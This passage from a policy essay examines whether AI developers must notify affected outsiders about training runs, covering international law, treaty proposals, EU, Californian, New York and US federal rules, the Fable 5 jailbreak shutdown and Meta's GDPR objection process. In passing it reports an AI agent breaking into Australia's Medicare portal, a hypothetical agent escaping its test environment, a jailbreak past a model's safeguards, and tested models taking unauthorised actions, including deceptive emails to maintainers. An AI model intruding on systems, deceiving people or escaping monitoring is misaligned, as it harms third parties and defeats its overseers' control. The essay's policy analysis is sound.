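The 2001 articles are annexed to General Assembly resolution 62/68. They are not a treaty, so they have legal force only where they restate customary law. It is as hard to argue that custom requires a six-month wait here as it is for rivers. The legal status of the precautionary principle is even less certain. Druzin and colleagues concede that lawyers continue to debate its exact legal contours, but their argument works only if the principle is binding.

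State practice, on which custom depends, also counts against all of these arguments. There is no public record of any government formally notifying another of a training run. The victims of intrusions have also put little emphasis on the duty to notify. In the Pulp Mills case, a company's notice could not replace the state's, yet after the Medicare breach the Australian prime minister's public complaint was about how OpenAI had given notice.

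This silence isn't conclusive, because a general duty can cover a technology that did not exist when the duty arose. States have accepted, for example, that existing international law governs autonomous weapons. The most defensible reading is that a state which confirms a specific risk of serious physical harm in another country must warn that country, even if the risk comes from a training run. No settled rule requires a state to announce a training run merely because it is large.

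### Proposals for a new rule

Some researchers would require notice by treaty. The most demanding proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a complete draft treaty with two compute thresholds. Governments would report every run above the lower threshold to a new international body before it started, and inspectors would have to approve it. The treaty would ban runs above the higher threshold, with some possible exceptions. If monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour, the body could pause a run until it judged the run safe. This goes well beyond notice and objection, since it would give the body the kind of veto over training runs above the lower threshold that the arbitrators in the Lake Lanoux case refused Spain over a French dam.

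*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would let national governments decide whether a frontier training run (a run at the leading edge of the technology) may go ahead. Each government would require a risk assessment before approving a run and independent evaluations during it. An international agency would monitor the national systems, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites. Only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips, so the penalty would come before the activity starts, as with the World Bank's loans.

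*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier proposals, recommends reporting duties for companies that rent out computing power and concludes that a treaty would need both the United States and China. That conclusion is surely right, and getting both countries to join is the main obstacle to a treaty.

A rule based on the size of a run would miss some of the danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concedes that restricting large runs is imprecise. Much of the danger is likely to come from further training or use of existing models, and better algorithms will let developers build dangerous models with less computation. A country could therefore receive every notice the rule required without being warned about the model that harmed it.

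Rivals also have reasons to keep training runs secret. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses a regime in which countries restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. A government that took such threats seriously would hesitate to announce where and when its largest run would begin, because a rival could use the notice to plan an attack. The paper calls for early agreements to prevent secret development, for example by tracking the location of AI chips or forbidding data centres in bunkers and on submarines.

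Nuclear arms control offers a more modest model. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before every launch of a strategic ballistic missile, giving the date, launch area and impact area. The notice was meant to keep the recipient from mistaking a test for an attack, and it gave the recipient no right to object.

An AI version of a missile launch notice might give the start date of a large run, the approximate amount of computation, whether the models would have access to the live internet, and whom to call if something went wrong. Diplomats would find this easier to agree on than Article 8, because the sender would not have to admit any risk or wait for a reply. But it would do less for the recipient, which could strengthen its defences but not ask for changes. It would also be harder to check than a missile launch notice. Satellites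 and radar can detect a launch within minutes, and nothing comparable exists for a training run.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments sent mismatched delegations to earlier talks in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

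The United States and China made more progress at a summit in Washington in September 2026. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to nearly identical government statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House gave no starting date for the channel, and that it remained unclear which incidents would justify its use and what each side would have to tell the other.

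Those details will be difficult to negotiate. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the Medicare breach would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Triolo added that before the two governments could warn each other, they would have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

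President Trump showed little interest in going further. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he told reporters after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that he did not want to open up American work while his country was ahead. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more open to cooperation. Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would be useful, but it would not oblige either country to say which model it is about to train or release.

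After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced that he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent described one firmer result, an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

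The incident channel corresponds to Article 17 of the 2001 articles, which requires a state to tell others without delay about an emergency that has already begun. Nothing the United States and China have announced corresponds to Article 8. The United States might tell China about an American agent that had escaped from its test environment, but not about the training run that produced it. Australia is not a party to the arrangement and would have no claim to either warning.

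## Whom must AI developers notify today?

No treaty obliges the United States to warn Australia about a training run, so any duty to give notice must currently come from domestic law. The European Union, California and New York have each passed laws on the largest models, while the US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. Most of these rules apply when a developer releases a model. Only the EU has a rule in force that can require notice before training ends, and no rule requires a developer to notify the people its model might harm.

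| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Timing | What becomes public | May an outsider respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Model that has used or will use 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that the model will | A list of models | No; the developer may |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (voluntary) | Same models | The Commission's AI Office | Risk report around release; incidents within 2 to 15 days | Summaries, where they help to reduce risk | No |
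| California, SB 53 | Model trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | At or before release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Safety framework and release report, but no incident reports | May report an incident or write to the developer |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same models as California | The public; a new state office | Disclosure statement every two years; incidents within 72 hours | Safety documents | No right to object |
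| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Planned run above 10²⁶ FLOP | Commerce Department | Before and during training | Nothing | No |
| US Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Secret test of hacking ability | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Nothing | No |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Training or releasing a frontier model | The company's own board and auditors | No fixed time | Nothing | No |

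### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra safety duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model carries such risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Article 52* of the Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks after the model meets this condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the Act, did not change this procedure.

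The developer in the earlier example knew when it approved its plan that the model would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A recital to the Act makes the same point about developers in general, since they have to reserve computing power in advance. On that reading, a developer that approves its plan on 1 March and starts training on 1 April must notify the Commission by 15 March, but it does not have to wait for an answer. If the run in the example lasted 90 days at a steady pace, it would cross the threshold on day 25, and a developer that waited until then could send its notice as late as day 39.

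The notice only has to show that the model meets the condition, so it may contain little beyond the amount of computation. The Commission could learn the size of a run without learning whether the model will have access to the live internet. The public learns even less, because the Commission publishes only a list of the models with systemic risk.

The right to object in Article 52 belongs to the developer. When a company notifies the Commission that its model crosses the threshold, it can attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission designates a model on other grounds, the developer can give new reasons and request a reassessment after six months. The river convention instead gives a similar right to the downstream state, which the project could harm.

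Outsiders have to use the Act's complaint rules. Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a national market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act, even if they have not been harmed themselves. But the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so a complaint about a training run goes first to an authority that does not supervise the model. Article 89 provides a direct route to the Commission, but only for downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model. A firm that uses a model in its medical chatbot can complain if it sets out the facts and the provisions it thinks the developer broke, but a hospital whose network the same model attacks cannot use this route. Complaints under both articles must allege a breach of the Act, so nobody can use them to object that a lawful run is too dangerous.

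Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a reasoned alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then designate the model as one with systemic risk, even if it falls below the threshold. An outsider with good evidence would probably do best to try to interest a member of the panel. But the panel does not have to take up the matter, and the Commission does not have to act on an alert.

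Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, agree to assess their models' systemic risks, normally with help from outside evaluators, and to send the AI Office a report around the time of release. They also agree to report serious incidents within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A developer that had signed would therefore report an intrusion like the Medicare breach to the AI Office within five days of learning of it, provided that it was serious enough to count. The Code would not require the developer to tell the owner of the portal.

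### California and New York

California's SB 53 relies much more on publication. It took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any computation spent on later training, so the model in the example above would fall well short. Under the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks in the report and state how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can remove trade secrets and security details but must describe what they removed and why.

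The report must include a way for people to contact the developer. The law doesn't require the developer to reply, and the report may appear on release day, so a reader who spots a problem may be too late to raise it before release.

Large developers use their models internally before release. The law requires them to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from this use about every three months. Only officials who need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

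Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office is only required to review developers' reports. From January 2027, the office will publish an anonymized annual summary.

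The law defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or a theft of the model's parameters, catastrophic harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage), and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. So although OpenAI is a Californian company and the law was already in force, the company apparently did not have to report the breach even to California.

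New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor had reportedly threatened to veto the original bill or replace its text with that of California's law, SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the compromise covers the same models as SB 53 and borrows much of its wording. Its differences from SB 53 mostly give the regulator more power. Large developers must file disclosure statements with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the office can write further reporting rules. BillTrack50 lists civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office could in principle use its rule-making power to require earlier notice,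 or notice to the victims of an intrusion.

### What Washington asks for

The United States once required developers to report planned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the Commerce Department, along with the results of safety tests, under an order President Biden issued in October 2023. In 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports on runs planned for the next six months. The reports would not have been public, and the department never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Linklaters notes.

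Agreements with individual companies have partly filled the gap. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may hand over model versions with reduced or no safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that both have renegotiated them.

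*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which the president issued in June, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify. The order says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

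Officials finished the detailed framework in early August, presented it to a handful of companies at the White House and declined to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported some of its contents, citing people familiar with the meeting. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, although one source told Nolan that it defines neither term clearly. Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. The framework appears to leave out models whose parameters anyone can download, which is odd because such releases are irreversible. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), dated 9 September, asked the president to release the document.

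The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is public but contains no commitment to notify outsiders. Each company promises internal controls during training and release, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. The controls are meant to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. If an auditor found that a model had broken into a hospital's systems, they would report this to the board, but nothing in the accord would require anyone to tell the hospital. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors.

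At a follow-up meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire those auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A separate federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the task force will consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups. This gives some outsiders a chance to comment on policy, but not on a particular model.

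### The Fable 5 shutdown

Ten days after the executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed one on two models from a single company.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers for weeks before the launch to attack Fable's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total.

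Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to speak to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

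On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Accounts of the 90-minute deadline differ. Herrera and Nolan place it before the formal order, whereas *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports, citing a person close to Anthropic, that the company had 90 minutes to comply with the order itself. Under either account, Anthropic had too little time to prepare a reasoned reply.

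The order, a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic now needed government approval before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. The company said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

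Anthropic flew technical staff to Washington that weekend, but talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. The company then trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after going offline.

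On the public evidence, the order looks disproportionate. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the single exploit in Amazon's report. But those are the company's own tests, and the jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them that it had added about 50 more. Outsiders can't determine what drove the decision because the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

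The legal basis is also uncertain. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department most likely used a 2018 law that lets it tell a company privately that certain exports need a licence. The department has often sent such letters to chip makers about particular customers, but never one this broad. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue.

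Customers had no warning either. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued the government over its loss of access, according to Mondaq. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to future models and to notify them promptly of any serious jailbreak. It also opened a programme through which outside researchers can submit jailbreaks to the company.

OpenAI was more cautious two weeks later. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". That seems right as long as companies expect export controls if they refuse.

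### Do the notices reach the people affected?

With few exceptions, AI developers do not have to notify the third parties their training runs affect. Mandatory incident reports go to officials, and so does the notice the EU requires for a large training run. Anyone can read the report California requires when a developer releases a model, but an affected third party, such as a water company, would have to know the report existed and look for it.

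Trusted partners are an exception. When Anthropic finished an earlier version of Mythos in April 2026, it gave the model to 12 technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more software companies, so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. These firms were potential victims, and they learned of the danger early enough to act. Executive Order 14409 builds on this idea by directing agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

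Trusted partners take part by invitation. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) counts roughly 100 approved organisations and finds no published criteria for joining. Officials can have a partner removed. Weeks before the shutdown, Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request. News reports suggest the company was South Korea's SK Telecom, which denied the suspected links to China.

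Security is a good reason to tell only the government. Criminals can also read a public notice that a model can break into a certain kind of system, and they can use a description of a jailbreak as instructions until the developer fixes the flaw. Evaluators learn most from testing a model without its safeguards, and no sensible developer would give that version to the public.

Expertise also matters, since a county hospital can't measure a model's hacking ability but CAISI can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, defends a division of labour in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. This approach should produce better evidence for later laws, which is valuable when nobody knows which risks will prove serious.

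Companies care most about speed. An earlier draft of the executive order asked for 90 days of access, which was later cut to 30. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that David Sacks, a technology investor who advises the president, called the cut "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases. Each extra recipient with a right to reply would add to the delay, but sending the same short warning to a thousand hospitals takes hardly any longer than sending it to one agency.

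The security argument also justifies much less secrecy than Washington practises. De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but she points out that the government has long published the thresholds in its export rules, such as encryption key lengths, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish thresholds for AI, keep their methods classified, and announce that a review took place, how long it lasted and how it ended. De Mooy would also give developers written reasons and an appeal to another authority, which Anthropic lacked in June.

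People outside government also have expertise. Amazon's researchers found a bypass that had not come up in those thousands of hours of official and private testing, though it proved minor. Their warning was the closest thing to a documented objection in the episode, and the government acted on it within a day because Jassy already had White House officials on the phone. A small company with the same evidence could have reported it to Anthropic but would have had no comparable route to the treasury secretary.

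Relying on the government also assumes that it will pass warnings on and harm nobody itself. News of the Medicare breach was slow to reach even Australia's prime minister. Government testing can also harm people directly. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute gave two models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards for a cybersecurity evaluation. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails to software maintainers.

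A government may also favour its political allies. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration granting early access to the Republican National Committee but not to the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but it would be hard to detect under an unpublished framework.

Bills in Congress would mostly increase the number of officials who are informed. The FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian agency, where, its co-sponsor Lori Trahan says, it "can be seen and questioned". The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department pass reports of serious incidents to congressional leaders and committees. Both would make a warning harder to suppress, but a hospital at risk would still depend on an official in Washington to forward it.

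People outside the United States are in an even weaker position. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that nobody outside the process knows whether the federal framework allows developers to share their models with foreign governments. If it does not, an American developer that wanted to let Australia test a model before release might have to choose between working with the Australian government and working with its own.

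## What happened when people could object to training on their data?

Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has let people in Europe object when a company trains a model on information about them. In 2024 and 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, went through most of a notice and objection procedure under this law before it trained on its European users' posts. It notified a regulator and then the users. Privacy groups objected, Meta waited eleven months, and a court ruled four days before training began.

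### The right to object

A company that uses personal data in the EU needs one of six legal grounds. One is consent, which requires a clear yes from each person. Another is legitimate interest, which a company can claim without asking anybody. The privacy organisation noyb gives the example of a bank's security camera. A thief would never agree to be filmed, but the bank has a good reason to film anyway. To rely on legitimate interest, a company must define the interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

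Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people can object at any time to a use of their data that rests on legitimate interest. They must usually give grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override theirs. For example, a woman hiding from a violent former partner would have a strong case for keeping old posts about her home town out of a model, but she could not use Article 21 to argue that nobody should train the model.

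A company that relies on legitimate interest may train on the data of people who don't respond, whereas a company that needs consent must leave them out. Meta chose legitimate interest. By noyb's estimate it has about 400 million monthly users in Europe, and many of them will never have opened an email about a privacy policy.

noyb argued that Meta should have asked for consent, and that it could have learned Europe's languages from the 10% or so of users who might say yes. That would still be 40 million people. noyb gave no technical evidence for the figure, but pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had built better models without access to social media data. That comparison may flatter both companies. Pesch, in *AI hot mess*, a critical account of the Meta litigation by a German legal academic, thinks it plausible that many or all of the leading models have trained on public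 posts from X and LinkedIn.

### Meta's first attempt

Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, about its plan to train AI on users' posts in March 2024. It notified users in June, in an email about a new privacy policy that would take effect on the 26th. Pesch calls the email cryptic because readers had to follow links through a confusing series of documents to discover that Meta wanted their posts for an "AI technology". Meta offered an objection form, but it was so deep in the apps' settings that journalists and influencers published step-by-step guides to finding it.

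On 6 June noyb announced that it had complained to regulators in eleven countries. It said that the new policy allowed Meta to use private content as well as public posts, and that users had no effective way to have their data forgotten. Four days later Meta said it would train only on public content and would leave out posts by minors. Within days the Irish regulator asked for a delay, and Meta agreed, though it said it was disappointed.

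Accounts of the pause differ. Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025), a law firm's favourable review of Meta's position, says that the company postponed voluntarily after feedback from regulators. noyb (2025) says that its complaints prompted the Irish regulator to halt the plan. The dates at least partly support noyb, because the regulator had known about the plan for roughly three months but asked for a delay only after the complaints. If Meta had notified only the regulator, training would probably have started that summer.

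### What changed in eleven months?

On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would begin training on 27 May. By then it had fixed the objection form, which the Irish regulator had found insufficient, and made other improvements that the regulator had recommended. Freshfields adds that Meta had developed ways to remove identifying details, such as phone numbers and credit card numbers, from the data before training.

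These changes are useful, but Meta made the largest concession, excluding private posts, before the pause and within days of noyb's complaints. Meta had also expanded the plan to include training on people's conversations with its AI assistant, which can be more revealing than anything they would post in public. Its privacy policy mentioned data from business partners too, although Meta later told a court that it would not train its Llama models on that data because it was useless for the purpose.

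The pause does not seem to have delayed Meta's other AI work much. The company released Llama 4 in April 2025, before it had trained on the European posts. It lost the use of one source of data for eleven months, which is a much smaller loss than an idle data centre.

### Who could use the form?

*Meta starts AI training with personal data (english version)* (2025), a guide from Datenschutz Hamburg, the regulator in the city where Meta has its German office, explains that users of the repaired form did not have to give reasons for objecting. An objection took effect once Meta confirmed it, and confirmed objections from 2024 remained valid. This was more generous than the ordinary rule in Article 21 of the GDPR, because Meta did not weigh users' grounds for objecting against its own grounds for using their data.

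Meta could also learn very little from the objections, because the form didn't require reasons. Such a form works well for withdrawing data, but it gives the developer no arguments to answer. People who did want to argue had little information to work with. The Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) complained to Meta that the company had not published its full balancing test, the analysis that concluded Meta's interests outweighed those of its users.

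The form's coverage depended on where the data came from.

| Data about a person | How could that person object? |
|---|---|
| Public posts, photos and comments on their own account | Through the form, without reasons |
| Photos and posts on someone else's account | Not through their own form; they could ask the account's owner to object, or ask for the content to be deleted |
| Posts by an institution's account | No route, according to Pesch |
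| Conversations with Meta's chatbots | No route in May 2025, according to Datenschutz Hamburg; Meta's form covered them by September |
| Data from other websites or licensed from other companies | A separate form that asked for more details and supporting documents |

A person who has never joined Facebook can easily appear in a friend's holiday photos there. The friend decides whether Meta may train on those photos, and may not know there is a choice. Even private messages can end up in training if someone else in the chat shares them with Meta's AI. Meta tells users who object that it may still train on information about them in other people's public posts.

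According to Freshfields, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, which heard the first German case, relied on a 2014 ruling about Google, in which the EU's highest court let people ask a search engine to remove results about them. The Cologne judges reasoned that Meta was looking for general patterns and not targeting anyone, so a person whose sensitive details appeared in someone else's post had to ask for their removal. The comparison with Google is weak in practice because people can search for their own names there, but nobody outside Meta can search its training data.

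The court also rejected the complaint about hidden forms, finding that an average user could object easily and that there were no relevant technical hurdles. Pesch's description of a form that users could hardly find dates from June 2024, so Pesch and the court may both be right about the version they considered. The Meta manager whose statement the judges relied on vouched only for the current version, so it is unclear whether everyone who tried to object in 2024 succeeded.

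### A deadline that the law does not contain

noyb and the Norwegian Consumer Council accused Meta of limiting the right to people who objected before 27 May. Under Article 21, people may object "at any time". Meta kept the form open after that date, but anyone who used it later could keep their data out of future training only. The Hamburg regulator told users that training data become an irrevocable part of a model and that nobody can yet remove the data's influence.

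The six weeks between Meta's announcement and the start of training were in effect the standstill. The Cologne court thought that was long enough to make an informed decision. It probably was for someone who read the notice and only had to fill in a form, but it was much less adequate for an organisation that had to work out what Meta was planning, write to the company, wait for a reply and prepare a lawsuit.

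Publishing a model makes the problem worse because, as noyb notes, Meta can hardly recall its Llama models once people have downloaded them. Pesch describes experiments in which researchers extracted personal contact details from language models. A model can also generate false statements about people in its training data, and these are hard to distinguish from memorized facts without access to that data.

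CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think-tank report supported by several technology companies, reaches a similar conclusion from a position friendlier to developers. It says the right to erasure, which relies on a company being able to find and delete a record, fits trained models poorly because what they learn is spread across their parameters. CERRE concludes that developers must build compliance into a model's design because they cannot add it afterwards.

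noyb argued that if a court found the training unlawful, Meta would have to delete the whole model wherever European data had been mixed with the rest, and might also face a group action for damages. A judge might hesitate to go that far. The International Court of Justice left Uruguay's pulp mill standing after finding that Uruguay had broken the rules on notice, and a model that millions of people use would be at least as awkward to dismantle.

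### Six hours in Cologne

The consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia wrote to Meta on 30 April 2025 and asked it to stop. On 12 May the association applied to the Cologne court for a provisional ban. It argued that Meta had no valid legal ground for the training, and that pooling data from Facebook and Instagram broke the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data. The judges heard the case on 22 May and rejected the application the next day.

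The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate economic interest in developing AI and needed a large, representative set of European data to do so. They held that, with the safeguards in place, users' rights did not outweigh that interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, had already accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest can justify training, depending on the case. The judges also decided that the Digital Markets Act bars a platform from linking one person's data across two services but allows it to put data from both into a single unstructured dataset.

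How the court reached its decision is more troubling. The official minutes of the six-hour hearing run to three pages and leave out the arguments, so Pesch relies mainly on two people who attended, one of them involved on the plaintiff's side. By their account, the judges spent three hours on the Digital Markets Act. Meta said an unpublished European Commission decision supported its position, but refused to hand the decision over because it contained business secrets. When the judges insisted, Meta emailed an excerpt of less than two pages. The judges then said the plan would clearly break the Act.

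They suggested that Meta wait another two or three months, or begin with the data from only one platform. Meta rejected both and said the second was impossible. The next day the court ruled in Meta's favour and cited the excerpt in support.

The regulators also disagreed with each other. The head of the Hamburg authority told the court that he had serious concerns and would start an urgent procedure to stop Meta in Germany. The night before, the Irish regulator had issued a one-page press release saying Meta could train lawfully if it took certain measures. The release cited no article of the GDPR, but according to Pesch's sources, the judges said they would probably have to follow the release. After the ruling, the Hamburg authority dropped its procedure for the sake of a consistent European position.

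The ruling's account of the facts is a greater weakness than an overnight change of mind, which can have good reasons. According to Pesch, the written judgment never mentions Llama, so the court weighed the risks to users without considering that Meta would train a general-purpose model on their posts and give it away. The court relied on informal statements by a product director in California for facts about Meta's safeguards. Pesch has no evidence that these statements were false, but the plaintiff had pointed out that they did not meet the formal requirements for sworn evidence.

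A court in emergency proceedings can only do a quick review. An impartial inquiry during the eleven-month pause could have established what Meta would train, on which data and with what risk of leaks. The judges could then have relied less on a press release and a two-page excerpt.

### Too late in Schleswig

SOMI, a Dutch foundation, brought the next case on 27 June, a month after training had begun. It asked the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein for a provisional ban. On 12 August the judges dismissed the application. They reasoned that it lacked urgency because SOMI had known about the plan since 14 April and had waited too long.

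Pesch objects that SOMI was challenging training already under way, not a future plan. She adds that Meta's April announcement was vague, and that the use of the posts for Llama itself became clear only at the Cologne hearing on 22 May. Her second point seems stronger, because if a court counts an objector's time from the first announcement, a developer gains by keeping that announcement vague.

Neither ruling settled whether the training was lawful. The Cologne court decided only whether to ban it provisionally, and the Schleswig court did not address the question.

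Despite these faults, Meta's users had more of a say than most people whose data go into models. Pesch, who criticises Meta throughout, accepts that its announcement and objection form gave users more control than rival companies had. Many users of X learned from a viral post that the company was training its Grok model on their tweets by default. LinkedIn reportedly began training before updating its privacy policy.

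### How can authors and websites refuse?

Data protection law covers information about people, so a novelist cannot use it to keep her novel out of a model, but she can use copyright law. The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computer analysis, unless the owner has reserved that right. If the work is online, the owner must reserve the right in a machine-readable form.

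Many websites object to training on their data with robots.txt, a text file that lists which parts of the site crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, may visit. It works as a standing objection, so the owner can refuse without waiting for a notice, and one file can address every developer at once.

But the file has to be in place before the crawler visits, and it applies only to the site that carries it. The novelist can add it to her own website, but she has no control over a bookshop's excerpt or a pirated copy. The file also doesn't block crawlers, so it works only if the company running the crawler chooses to respect it. A site's own records show visits from crawlers that identify themselves, but not what a developer later used for training.

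A model's output is sometimes evidence that the model was trained on a particular work. Pesch notes that researchers have extracted nearly word-for-word copies of copyrighted texts from language models. An author who finds her own pages this way has a good reason to complain. If she finds nothing, the developer may still have used her book, because models reproduce only some of their training data.

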